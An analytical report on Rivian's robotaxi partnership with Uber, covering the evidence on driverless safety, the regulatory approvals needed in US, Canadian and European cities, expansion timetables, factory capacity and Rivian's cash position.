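Waymo grew quickly once its cars were driverless. It reported its first million driverless miles in February 2023, with two collisions serious enough for a police report. The Verge reported that it had reached 22 million by June 2024, and two years later it had 12 times as many. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. If Rivian follows the same pattern, most of the uncertainty is about when it will give its first driverless ride. The need to build thousands of cars could also slow Rivian, a constraint that Waymo did not face in its early growth.

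### What Rivian has shown so far

Rivian has published very little evidence of any of the four kinds. The driver-assistance systems in its customers' vehicles are all Level 2, and the owners chosen to test the next one must keep their experience confidential. As far as is known, Rivian has not announced any driverless miles, takeover rate or safety case.

Rivian was also missing from the list of companies with California permits to test with a safety driver, which MOVEMNT published alongside the state's figures for 2024. It may have obtained a permit since then. Level 2 systems don't need one, so the state's testing records would not include Rivian's work on customers' cars.

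In September 2025 Rivian recalled about 24,000 R1s because their hands-free highway system could fail to recognise a vehicle ahead at low speed. It fixed the fault with a software update. An attentive driver could brake if this happened, but a robotaxi with the same fault would need another part of its system to catch the error.

The framework agreement says only that Rivian "intends to develop" the self-driving system. Mathews reads this as a sign that the company still has a long way to go. She is probably right, but the phrase is weak evidence, because lawyers would describe an unfinished product this way even if a prototype was already driving well.

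### The safety plan

Rivian's framework agreement requires it to design and carry out a safety plan for each deployment. The next words are redacted, but the following sentence mentions "such approval", so Uber presumably has to approve the plan. The criteria must apply broadly to all autonomous vehicles on Uber's platform, which should stop Uber from setting a special requirement for Rivian.

Exhibit A, which defines the plan, is missing from the public copy. Uber's guidelines of December 2025 use the same term and probably give a good idea of the contents. They ask for five things:

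- a description of the service, with a map and the operating domain
- the developer's approach to safety, which can summarise a safety case
- compliance with laws and industry standards
- a procedure for responding to incidents
- monthly figures on collisions, traffic citations, complaints and other signs of trouble

Uber discusses the plan with the developer and watches a demonstration before deciding whether to allow the cars on its app. It does not review all the underlying evidence or set one numerical threshold for every partner. Under the guidelines, the developer remains responsible for deciding whether the car is safe enough for public roads. Uber's approval would therefore mean that it found Rivian's argument credible, which is much weaker evidence of safety than an independent test.

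Uber has reason to examine Rivian more closely than it would a company that only lists cars on its app, because Uber may own Rivian's cars. It should also know more, since Rivian must tell it about major changes to the Level 4 software and hardware.

The companies are to agree on safety standards and performance levels in a deployment plan for each city, and these plans may include firm numbers. The San Francisco plan, for instance, could limit how often a vehicle brakes hard per 1,000 miles. Rivian must keep the documents behind its safety plan for a period after each deployment ends, the length of which is redacted, so an investigator could later check what Rivian knew.

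Outsiders will get their first solid evidence once the cars are running. Federal rules require operators of driverless cars to report their crashes, and Waymo uses these reports for its comparison. Anyone who also knew the Rivians' mileage could make the same comparison for them.

### Whether 2028 is feasible

The best argument for 2028 is that AI has improved so much that older companies' timelines are a poor guide. Waymo had to develop much of its technology itself, while Rivian can train a network on recordings and buy a lidar for a few hundred dollars. Scaringe is also counting on customers' data and the RAP1 computer, according to Quartz. Tesla's experience gives this argument some support. Tesla had unsupervised cars in Austin about two years after it switched to a single neural network in early 2024. The same interval from Rivian's first customer tests of door-to-door driving, planned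 for this month, would end in December 2028.

The target is also modest, since a few dozen cars on selected streets in dry weather would count as a launch. Limiting the streets and weather avoids many of the rare situations that make driverless operation difficult.

But better AI speeds up writing the software more than it speeds up proving that the cars can drive safely without a driver. It cannot make a steering motor age faster to show how the motor will fail, and testing a car through a year's weather still takes a year. The comparison with Tesla also makes Rivian's prospects look better than they are, because Tesla had been collecting data from a much larger fleet for years before 2024, and two years later it still had only a few unsupervised cars.

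Rivian's plan leaves little room for delay, and the company has already moved the release of customers' cars with the new sensors to 2027. If Rivian needed the same 15 months as Nuro between its first tests with safety drivers and its public launch, it would have to start testing the robotaxi by about October 2027 to launch before the end of 2028. Nuro's launch with Lucid slipped from 2026 to 2027 even though Nuro had far more driverless experience than Rivian.

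Rivian can build on Waymo's and Tesla's work, so the sceptics' case is also weak in assuming that Rivian will need as long as those companies did. A small launch in late 2028 is therefore possible, but only if almost everything goes to plan, and 2029 looks more likely.

Even if the robotaxis launched on time, Rivian would not yet have much of a crash record. If it ran 100 test cars from October 2027 to the end of 2028, they would cover about 6 million miles, most of them probably with a safety driver. That is less than half the 14 million needed to test for serious injuries, even if none occurred. California requires only 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without, according to Automotive Fleet. An average human driver would have about an 83 per cent chance of covering 50,000 miles without an injury crash, so a clean record over that distance would be almost no evidence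 that the car was safer than a human driver. Uber would have to base its decision mostly on simulation and Rivian's safety case.

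## Where and when the service may operate

A driverless Rivian can operate as a robotaxi only where the law allows the car to be sold, driven without a human, and used for paid rides. A different authority usually decides each question. Uber and Rivian have named only the first two cities in this table, and the other three are examples.

| | Selling the car | Driving without a human | Charging passengers |
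|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | US safety standards | California's motor vehicle department | California's utilities commission |
| Miami | US safety standards | State law, with no special permit | State law, with extra insurance |
| Toronto | Canadian safety standards | Ontario | City of Toronto |
| Munich | EU type approval | German federal and state authorities | Local transport authority |
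| London | British vehicle approval | UK government | UK government, with Transport for London's consent |

Under the Master Framework Agreement, Rivian is responsible for obtaining the approvals to build the cars and operate their driving system in every market that has a deployment plan. Uber must obtain the approvals for its app and ride service, and keep the cars legal to operate once they are in use. Uber must also help Rivian get its permits, and each company must give the other the information it needs to deal with regulators.

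Rivian's duty to obtain approvals covers only those that exist. If a Canadian province bans Level 4 cars, Rivian does not breach the contract by failing to get a permit there. San Francisco may need a different split of responsibilities, which the city's deployment plan could set.

### San Francisco: permission to drive

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. It adopted its current rules in April 2026. They set three stages, which Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes:

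1. Rivian gets a permit to test with a safety driver, and its cars drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode.
2. Rivian gets a permit to test with nobody at the wheel, and the cars drive another 50,000 miles.
3. Rivian gets a deployment permit, which allows it to operate outside a test programme.

Members of the public may ride in test cars, but only for free, according to the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

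Twenty cars driving 100 miles a day would finish the miles for each stage in 25 days, but the safety case will probably take much longer. The DMV now requires one for each permit, covering at least 14 safety topics, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). For driverless cars, it must include the average and maximum delay between the car and a remote assistant. Uber seems set to provide the remote operators, so Rivian would need Uber's help with its own safety case.

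A complete application doesn't guarantee a deployment permit. The DMV must first be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define. Changes to the service can also need approval. Covington points out that even operating on different days can require a permit modification, with more test miles and paperwork.

### San Francisco: permission to charge

To charge fares, a company also needs authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services as charter-party carriers, the category that includes limousines. The applicant must already have the DMV's deployment permit, and it needs insurance and a passenger safety plan that explains, for example, how a blind passenger will find the right car.

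The commissioners vote on a company's first application, and staff can approve later expansions. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gives the dates for Waymo:

| Area | Filed with the CPUC | Approved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 months |
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | January 2024 | March 2024 | 6 weeks |
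| San José and nearby areas | March 2025 | May 2025 | 8 weeks |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6½ months |

The second and third applications went quickly because Waymo was extending a service the commission already knew. In the fourth, staff asked for more information on how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars and protect riders during a major disruption. Rivian's service would be new, so the first row is the best guide to how long its approval might take. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, waited about as long. It filed in November 2021, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*, and won approval about seven months later.

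California cities cannot veto a robotaxi service. San Diego's transit operator objected to Waymo's latest expansion because stalled cars might block its trolleys, and argued that local governments should have a say. Commission staff replied that local control was a question for the commission's general rulemaking, not for one company's application. In November, after an incident at a San Diego trolley station, local officials were still asking for more control (Murga, 2026, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*). Airports are an exception because a robotaxi company needs an airport's consent to serve it. Uber could therefore get permission to operate throughout San Francisco and still be unable to offer driverless rides to the airport.

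### Which company would apply

The contract's division of duties fits California's rules poorly. Rivian is supposed to get the driving permit and Uber the permission for the ride service, but the commission requires the carrier itself to hold the DMV's deployment permit. One possible solution is the approach used in Uber's deal with Lucid and Nuro, where Nuro, the developer of the driving system, obtained the commission's permit for passenger tests, as Future Transport-News reported in *Nuro receives California permit to test robotaxi passenger service*.

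If Rivian did the same, it would become the licensed carrier for cars that Uber or a fleet partner owned. The commission generally requires carriers to own or lease their vehicles, according to the CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal from September. Uber might therefore have to lease its robotaxis back to Rivian on paper.

The rules may change before that becomes necessary. In August 2025, the CPUC (2025) opened a rulemaking that covers partnerships between robotaxi operators and other passenger carriers, which is the arrangement Uber and Rivian are planning.

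### Working back from 2028

Nuro's timeline suggests how early Rivian has to start. According to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026), Nuro began testing the Lucid with safety drivers in December 2025, received a driverless test permit for that car in May 2026 and removed the drivers in November, 11 months after testing began.

Suppose Rivian also needs 11 months to reach driverless tests, three months for those tests and the DMV's review (an assumption), and eight months at the commission, as Waymo did. These steps would take 22 months in total, so Rivian would have to begin testing with safety drivers by about the end of February 2027 to charge its first San Francisco passenger by the end of 2028.

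This is much earlier than the October 2027 start implied by Nuro's planned 15 months from first tests to launch. Nuro's plan leaves at most about four months between its first driverless tests of the Lucid and its public launch. Nuro can meet that schedule only if regulators move faster than they did for Waymo, or if some of the work is already under way. Rivian and Uber could also open with free rides under the commission's pilot programme, but they promised "commercial" service in 2028 in their announcement.

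### Miami

Florida's rules are much simpler. Under a 2019 state law, a fully autonomous car may operate with no human on board, and the driving system is legally considered the operator. The car must meet federal safety standards and be able to reach a safe stop if its driving system fails. Florida does not require a minimum number of test miles or a safety case.

The same law lets a company carry paying passengers in such cars if it has at least $1 million of liability insurance for each car in service. Cities and counties may not add their own taxes, fees or permit requirements, although airports and seaports may charge fees. Miami therefore has no equivalent of the eight-month process at California's utilities commission.

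Waymo still needed about a year to open to the public in Miami. It announced its Miami service in December 2024, then prepared and tested its cars there until it admitted its first public riders in early 2026. Rivian would have to do the same preparation and testing.

If the robotaxi isn't ready until autumn 2028, service could start in Miami that year while the companies wait for permits in San Francisco. They could then say they had launched in 2028, though in one city instead of two. A Miami launch would be weaker evidence of safety than a San Francisco launch because no Florida regulator would have reviewed Rivian's safety case beforehand, so Uber's own review would matter more.

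### The federal rules

In the United States, a car's manufacturer certifies that it meets federal safety standards, and no federal agency has to approve it before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if the car does not meet the standards. Rivian already certifies the R2 this way.

A robotaxi with the usual steering wheel, pedals and mirrors should fit the same standards as an ordinary car. Rivian hasn't shown the vehicle, but its plan to convert ordinary R2s suggests that it will keep those parts. If Rivian removed them, it might need an exemption, and the long-standing limit on exemptions is 2,500 cars a year per manufacturer. At that rate, the 10,000 cars of Phase 1 would take four years.

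The framework agreement also defines a term for the NHTSA order that requires crash reports, but the term does not appear again in the unredacted text. A redacted clause probably states which company files the reports.

Congress could override much of California's system. In May 2026 it was considering the SELF-DRIVE Act, which would stop states from restricting driverless cars whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. Sidley considered the bill's prospects uncertain. If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it would have to be reintroduced, so Rivian cannot sensibly plan on skipping the California permits.

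### Canada

Canada's federal government sets the safety standards for new cars, and the provinces decide whether a car may drive itself. British Columbia banned the use of Level 3, 4 and 5 systems on its roads in 2024, which rules out Vancouver unless the province lifts the ban. Ontario has allowed driverless tests under a pilot programme, and Quebec generally requires a government-approved pilot project.

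Toronto is the most plausible first Canadian city for Uber and Rivian. Permission to test there might not allow them to run a permanent commercial service, and the city has its own licensing rules for ride-hailing companies.

### The European Union and Britain

In the EU, a manufacturer needs official approval for each type of car before selling it. The EU created an approval for fully driverless systems in 2022, but only for small series of up to 1,500 cars per type a year across the union. The European Commission said in 2025 that it wanted to loosen the limit. If the limit still applied in 2030 and 2031, Rivian could put at most 3,000 R2 robotaxis on EU roads in those two years, enough for a modest service in several cities but not for a large share of Phase 2.

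EU approval covers the vehicle, but national law determines where it may drive. Germany has allowed Level 4 cars since 2021 in areas that the authorities approve in advance. A human supervisor must be available remotely to approve certain manoeuvres or switch the car off. France allows driverless passenger services on set routes or in set zones. Countries without such laws may have to pass them first, so Germany and France are more likely than most countries to be early markets.

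Britain has its own vehicle approvals and its own self-driving law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The government planned to permit pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, which gives London the kind of veto that San Diego's transit operator wanted.

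### What Rivian promised about cars for other countries

Rivian must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to ensure that its cars can be approved, or at least imported and used, in the markets where Uber wants them. This duty covers only cars that Rivian sells or leases to Uber or its fleet partners after completing the fourth investment milestone. Rivian could therefore deliver thousands of robotaxis before then without designing any of them for Europe.

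Rivian also need not meet approval requirements that are "substantially more onerous" than those in certain reference markets, unless it agrees otherwise in a deployment plan. Rivian redacted the names of these markets. If they include Germany, Rivian would probably have to meet the requirements in most of the EU. If they are only the United States and Canada, Rivian could argue that EU approval goes beyond what it promised, because the EU requires official approval before sale, while the United States and Canada let manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

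Even under the broader reading, Rivian promised only to try to obtain approval. If it applied in good time and a European authority refused, Uber would have little basis for complaint.

### If a permit is suspended

California can restrict a robotaxi service without closing it. The DMV can limit the number of cars, their speed, where they operate or the weather they drive in, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area, and the manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes. The law SB 1246 adds local penalties of up to $10,000 for blocking emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. Starting in 2028, the year Rivian's service is due, it also requires stronger support from operators, according to IBTimes UK's *California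 Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

A full suspension by the DMV would also stop the paid service, because the carrier's passenger authority from the commission lapses automatically with its DMV permit. Under the commission's September proposal, the DMV would have to restore the permit first. Commission staff could then restore the passenger authority if the carrier showed that it had fixed the problem.

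If Rivian lost an approval, it would have to notify Uber promptly and try to regain the approval. Both companies could suspend any duties they could no longer lawfully perform, and Uber would have to make reasonable efforts to move the affected cars to other cities. Similar rules would apply if Uber lost an approval, but the visible text does not require Uber to move the cars in that case.

If California suspended Rivian's permit for six months while Uber had 500 of the cars in San Francisco, Uber might move 100 to Miami, but Miami might not have enough passengers or depot space for the rest. If each car cost $75,000 and lasted five years, the 400 idle cars would lose $3 million in value over the six months. Uber or the fleet partner would bear that loss first, even if Rivian's software had caused the suspension. The rules on compensation are redacted.

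A suspension does not extend the ten-year contract, though it could lead to talks on a new purchase schedule.

In October 2023 the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. The contract lets Uber move Rivians to another state after a California suspension, but if a fault in the shared software caused the suspension, the cars would still have that fault in the new state.

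### Twenty-five cities: two timetables

Rivian and Uber announced a plan to reach 25 cities by the end of 2031, but the expansion Scaringe described to Sriram and Roy in October would take about 18 months. If the service launched in mid-2028, that expansion would finish at the end of 2029, two years earlier than announced.

| | Cities added | Period | Average time per city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 23 | Mid-2028 (assumed) to end of 2031 | 8 weeks |
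| Scaringe in October | 23 | 18 months | 3½ weeks |
| Waymo, from Phoenix to Atlanta | 4 | October 2020 to June 2025 | 14 months |

The Waymo row counts metropolitan areas open to the public. It understates Waymo's current pace because Waymo spent much of that period proving its technology and has expanded faster since. Rivian could also expand faster because Uber already has customers and local staff in most large cities.

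Even with permission to operate in a city, a company may not be ready to start service there. *Waymo approved to start rides in Sacramento, San Diego* (CBS News, 2026) reports that when California cleared Waymo for the two cities in August 2026, the company said it would offer rides there in the future. Uber and Rivian will also have to set up depots and test the cars in each city. At Scaringe's pace, they would do this in several cities at once, with a driving system that had only just begun to work without a human.

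The two timetables may not cover the same cities. The announcement mentions the United States, Canada and Europe, while the Reuters account of Scaringe's remarks names no countries. An expansion limited to American states with permissive rules could go much faster than one that needed EU approval and German operating permits. If Scaringe meant all three regions, Rivian would have to start the European applications before carrying its first passenger in Miami.

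The announced date is the more realistic of the two. The companies could still meet it if the launch slipped to the middle of 2029, since they would then have to add a city about every six weeks. By the end of 2031, most of the 25 cities would probably be in the United States, with only a few in Canada and Europe.

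## Whether Rivian can build the cars and pay for the work

Rivian should have ample factory space for 10,000 robotaxis by the time Uber wants them. Paying to develop them is harder, because Rivian used more than $3 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026. Uber's five payments together would last less than four months at that rate.

### R2 production in Illinois

Rivian builds all its vehicles in Normal, Illinois. It made 19,751 there in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier (Hansen, *R2 becomes Rivian’s top seller as construction progresses at $5B Georgia plant*, 2026). Its delivery forecast for 2026 is about 60 per cent above the 42,247 vehicles it delivered in 2025.

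The R2 outsold the two R1 models combined, and also the vans, so it must have made up more than a third of the quarter's 19,248 deliveries. That is at least 6,417 cars, an annual rate of about 25,700. Output is still rising. Rivian has added a second shift, and Scaringe told Sriram and Roy to expect more R2s in the fourth quarter.

In late 2025, the trade site EVMagz put the Normal plant's planned R2 capacity at up to 155,000 vehicles a year. The table shows how long Rivian would take to build the robotaxis if it built no other R2s.

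| Rate of production | R2s a year | Time for 10,000 | Time for 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest rate that fits third-quarter deliveries | 25,700 | 5 months | 2 years |
| Normal at full R2 capacity | 155,000 | 3½ weeks | 4 months |
| Normal plus the first phase of the Georgia factory | 455,000 | 8 days | 6 weeks |

Rivian will have other customers, but Uber wants its cars delivered over several years. If Uber took 3,000 a year (a hypothetical figure), that would use 2 per cent of the Normal plant's R2 capacity.

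Private buyers will have to fill most of the rest, and Rivian is counting on cheaper versions to attract them. The cheaper versions due in 2027 include one priced at $48,490, according to WardsAuto, and another at $45,000.

### The Georgia factory

Rivian's second factory is under construction near Social Circle, an hour east of Atlanta. Rivian announced the $5 billion project in late 2021, paused it, and held a groundbreaking ceremony in the third quarter of 2025, the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2025) reported. In April 2026, Rivian raised the planned capacity of the first phase by half, to 300,000 vehicles a year. Production should start in late 2028 with the R2 and two sister models, the R3 and R3X.

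In its summary of the Uber contracts, Rivian does not say which plant will build the robotaxis. The first ones almost certainly have to come from Normal, because the Georgia plant is due to open in late 2028, too late to supply cars for testing and the start of a service that year. Georgia could build later ones, including those for Phase 2.

A federal loan of up to $4.5 billion should pay for much of the factory. Rivian expects to draw on it by early 2027, if it meets the loan's conditions. Demand is less certain. The factory's first phase alone could make more than four times as many vehicles as Rivian expects to deliver in 2026, and the federal tax incentive for electric cars has ended. *Rivian continues to ramp with R2 even as EV market growth slows* (Weintraub, 2026) describes the R2 as on track despite the weaker market.

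A delay at the Georgia plant would do little harm to Phase 1, because the Normal plant has enough capacity for it. Weak R2 sales would do more harm, because Rivian needs the income to keep developing the robotaxi.

### What could still slow the robotaxi

A robotaxi needs parts that an ordinary R2 may lack, and Rivian can build robotaxis only as fast as it receives the scarcest part. If a supplier could make only 100 backup steering units a week, 10,000 robotaxis would take almost two years, no matter how many ordinary R2s Rivian built.

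A chip shortage could limit how many cars Rivian can build. Rivian is already dealing with a shortage, according to Hansen, and McDonough told investors that the company was working to manage rising memory costs. The self-driving computer uses a lot of fast memory, so the shortage could affect the robotaxi more than an R2 without that computer.

Each car's sensors also need careful calibration. If a lidar sat one degree out of line and nobody corrected it, the car would place a pedestrian 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres from their true position. A robotaxi has no driver to compensate for that error, so Rivian will probably spend longer checking each one before delivery.

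### What Rivian loses on each car

Rivian's cost of goods sold per vehicle fell by more than $12,000 between the second and third quarters of 2026, but the company still loses money on each car, Sriram and Roy reported. Before the R2 arrived, costs had already fallen by nearly $19,000 per vehicle in the year to the third quarter of 2025, according to Bloomberg News' *Rivian Cost Cuts Pay Off With Smaller-Than-Expected Loss* (2025).

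The latest fall in average cost per vehicle probably exaggerates how much more efficient Rivian has become. The R2 is a cheaper car than the R1, so selling more of them lowers the average cost even if no single model becomes cheaper to build. It also lowers the average price. Rivian's automotive revenue per vehicle delivered fell from about $87,600 in the first quarter to $80,500 in the third. *Rivian raises 2026 guidance after Q3 revenue growth* (Vimal, 2026) reports a similar pattern over a year, with deliveries up 46 per cent and revenue up 38 per cent.

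Higher volume also lowers the cost of each vehicle by spreading fixed costs over more of them. Rivian's cost of revenue in the first quarter included $122 million of depreciation, the charge for wear on its factories and machines. That was almost $11,800 for each vehicle delivered. The same amount spread over the third quarter's deliveries would be about $6,300 per vehicle.

Gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells, barely changed, from $179 million in the second quarter to $176 million in the third, according to the totals that 雷 published and Rivian's first-quarter results. Those figures include profits from software and services, which earned $181 million in the first quarter, while vehicles lost $62 million, or about $6,000 each. If services kept the same margin in the third quarter, vehicles lost about $55 million, or just under $3,000 each.

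Dividing Rivian's net loss by its deliveries gives a much worse figure, a loss of about $47,000 per vehicle. That includes the cost of showrooms, head office and research on cars Rivian has yet to sell. It is therefore a poor guide to what one more R2 would cost, though Rivian still has to fund those expenses.

### How long the cash would last

At the end of September 2026, Rivian had $5.5 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its free cash flow was minus $1.124 billion for the third quarter and minus $3.048 billion for the first nine months, an average outflow of $339 million a month. At that rate, each sum below would last the number of months shown.

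| | Amount | At the nine-month average | At the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's next payment | $250 million | 0.7 months | 0.7 months |
| Uber's first payment | $300 million | 0.9 months | 0.8 months |
| All five Uber payments | $1.25 billion | 3.7 months | 3.3 months |
| Rivian's cash in September | $5.5 billion | 16.2 months | 14.7 months |

At those rates, Rivian's own cash would run out around the start of 2028, before the robotaxi service is due to start. A credit line and a $1 billion loan from Volkswagen, which Rivian expected in October, would bring the total available to about $7.1 billion and last Rivian into the spring or early summer of that year. Rivian's actual use of cash will differ, since higher R2 sales should reduce it and building the Georgia factory will increase it.

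Rivian can also sell more shares, as it did in July. According to its accounts, Rivian had $4.83 billion at the end of March, received $1.3 billion from Volkswagen and Uber, and used $1.97 billion over the next six months. That would have left about $4.16 billion, but it had $5.5 billion, so the July sale probably raised most of the $1.3 billion difference. Other investors therefore probably gave Rivian about as much in one month as Uber may invest by 2031, and they did not require a driverless car in return.

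Hansen also quotes $13 billion for Rivian's "available cash and targeted future capital". That is roughly the sum of the $7.1 billion, the federal loan, the last $500 million or so from Volkswagen and the $950 million that Uber has yet to pay. If Rivian calculated it this way, the total depends on Rivian meeting every one of Uber's milestones. It would also include $494 million of the federal loan that is interest added to the debt, which Rivian can't spend. The rest of that loan is for the factory, so it would not pay for driving software.

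### Adjusted EBITDA and the abandoned target

Adjusted EBITDA is meant to show whether a company's everyday business makes money, so it also leaves out items that the company considers unusual or that use no cash. Rivian calculated it like this for the first quarter of 2026:

| | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −416 |
| Add back net interest | +15 |
| Remove a small tax credit | −2 |
| Add back depreciation and amortisation | +202 |
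| Add back employees' pay in shares | +207 |
| Remove other income | −478 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | −472 |

The adjustments made the loss look larger because they removed other income, which included a one-off accounting gain of $506 million on Mind Robotics, a company Rivian had stopped including in its own accounts. Such adjustments usually make a loss look smaller.

Adjusted EBITDA also leaves out spending on factories and equipment, so a company can report a positive figure and still use up its cash. In the first nine months of 2026, Rivian's adjusted EBITDA was minus $1.286 billion, and its free cash flow was more than twice as negative.

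The only reason Rivian gave in March for abandoning its target of a positive figure in 2027 was higher research spending from "the acceleration of its autonomy roadmap". It did not say how much more it would spend or set a new date.

Little of the extra spending had appeared in Rivian's results by the autumn. Rivian spent $1 billion on research, sales and administration in the first quarter, which was almost over when it signed the deal, and $1.06 billion in the third. In April, it forecast an adjusted EBITDA loss of $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion for 2026. By its third-quarter report, it expected a loss of $1.75 billion to $1.85 billion.

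Most of the bill is probably still to come, given that the target Rivian gave up was for 2027, though the company may instead have made savings elsewhere. Rivian also cut its forecast for 2026 capital spending by more than $500 million, to between $1.4 billion and $1.5 billion. If it has only postponed that spending, it will need that money in 2027 too.

### Volkswagen's larger investment

Volkswagen matters far more to Rivian's finances than Uber does.

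| | Volkswagen | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value | $5.8 billion | $1.25 billion |
| Money in 2026 | $1 billion for shares in April; $1 billion loan due in October | $300 million for shares; $250 million more expected |
| Still to come after 2026 | About $500 million | Up to $700 million |
| Latest condition that Rivian met | Winter tests of the cars' electronics | Signing the partnership |
| First product | Low-cost electric car for Europe, 2027 | Robotaxi, 2028 |

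The $500 million is derived from Dolphin Research's summary of Rivian's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, when Rivian expected up to $2.5 billion more from Volkswagen, including $2 billion in 2026. The loan runs for ten years and is non-recourse, which normally means the lender can claim only the assets backing the loan if the borrower fails to repay.

Rivian also earns revenue from its joint venture with Volkswagen. According to EVMagz, the venture brought in $214 million in the third quarter of 2025, more than half of Rivian's software and services revenue. Total software and services revenue has since grown by 45 per cent, to $605 million a quarter. Rivian will earn no revenue from Uber until it has cars to deliver.

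In October, Scaringe dismissed reports of trouble fitting Rivian's software into Volkswagen's cars as "noisy" and called the relationship "very positive". He told Sriram and Roy that the first Volkswagen with Rivian's technology was on track for 2027. Volkswagen will also license the technology behind Rivian's AI assistant. Scaringe has an incentive to speak well of his largest backer, so the winter tests are better evidence that the work is going well. If Volkswagen cut back, Rivian could lose more revenue in a year than the roughly $215 million a year that Uber's investment would average through 2031.

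### What investors have made of it

By 12 November, Rivian's shares had fallen 12 per cent below the price Uber paid. On its own, the fall is weak evidence about the robotaxi plan, because Rivian also issued many new shares and kept losing money over those eight months.

Rivian's shares rose sharply on 30 October, according to StockStory's *Why is Rivian (RIVN) stock soaring today* (2026). Rivian had published its third-quarter results the day before, and Scaringe had predicted that it would reach the $250 million milestone by the end of the year. But the results alone could explain the rise. Rivian lost 48 cents a share, less than the 64 cents analysts had expected, as Walen reported in *Rivian Automotive (NASDAQ:RIVN) Releases Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.16 EPS* (2026).

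That 48 cents is probably an adjusted figure. dpa-AFX's *Rivian Automotive Inc. Q3 Loss Drops* (2026) gives the reported loss as $913 million, or 63 cents a share. The 15-cent difference totals about $220 million, close to what Rivian pays its staff in shares each quarter.

### The case that Uber is paying for work Rivian needs anyway

Rivian needs better driving software to sell cars to the public. WardsAuto points out that Rivian's third-generation hardware is also meant for customers' cars, and Rivian had presented the chip, the lidar and the driving model three months before it signed with Uber. Its research spending was also already rising, and reached $458 million in the first quarter of 2026, 20 per cent more than a year earlier. Rivian attributed the increase mainly to autonomy software, cloud computing and preparations for the R2.

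If Rivian would have built most of this technology without Uber, Uber's money should be compared only with the costs the robotaxi adds, such as backup steering, special tooling, driverless tests and a safety case, rather than with the whole autonomy budget. Mathews suggests that Rivian may be using Uber's cash and orders to help finance its autonomy programme, which fits this view.

Private owners so far pay Rivian little for the software. To bring in $400 million a year at $49.99 a month, Rivian would need about 667,000 subscribers, more than nine times its expected deliveries for 2026. Better software also helps Rivian sell cars, but the effect on sales is hard to measure. Without robotaxis, Rivian might well have developed the same technology more slowly and stopped short of Level 4 for some years.

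### The case that the deal costs Rivian more than it brings in

Rivian spent $1.745 billion on research and development in the year to March 2026. Uber's investment would average about an eighth of that per year if Rivian met every milestone. Uber would pay most of the money only after Rivian had done the work, so Rivian would cover the full cost of work toward any milestone it missed.

Uber gets shares at the average market price for its cash, so the investment isn't a subsidy, and Rivian showed in July that it could sell shares to others. Uber's promise of future cash could be valuable if other investors became reluctant to buy Rivian's shares, provided Rivian was still solvent. The more unusual part of Uber's offer is that it gives Rivian a first customer for 10,000 robotaxis.

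The abandoned 2027 target is the best evidence that the cost is large, but it is not conclusive. "Acceleration" could mean that Rivian is spending money in 2027 that it would otherwise have spent in 2029. In that case, the total might rise only slightly, though Rivian would need the cash earlier.

A rough threshold helps here. Suppose the deal raises Rivian's costs for three years, from 2027 to 2029. Uber's full $1.25 billion would cover an extra $417 million a year, equal to about a quarter of the research budget. The $300 million that Uber has already paid would cover only $100 million a year. (This leaves out any profit on the cars and their software.)

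An extra $417 million a year is a lot, so the full investment could plausibly cover the costs the robotaxi adds. It could not cover the whole autonomy programme for long, and Rivian will probably have to pay for much of the robotaxi work before Uber's money arrives. The deal therefore makes more sense as a way to share the cost of technology Rivian wants for its own cars than as a business that pays for itself before 2030.

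### The figures that would decide it

| Figure | Good for Rivian | Bad for Rivian | Public so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly cost of the robotaxi | Well below $400 million | Well above $400 million | Only total research spending |
| Timing of Uber's last $700 million | Spread over the work | Mostly at the final milestone | Through 2031, with no dates for each payment |
| Profit on each robotaxi, including software fees | Positive from the first cars | Negative until Phase 2 | Rivian still loses money on its cars overall |
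| Private owners who pay for self-driving features | Hundreds of thousands | Tens of thousands | The price of the features |

The first figure matters most, and Rivian could publish it without revealing anything about the milestones. If it doesn't, its 2027 forecast should give the first useful clue. If R2 sales grow as planned and Rivian still expects an adjusted EBITDA loss close to that of 2026, it is probably spending far more on autonomy than Uber is investing.
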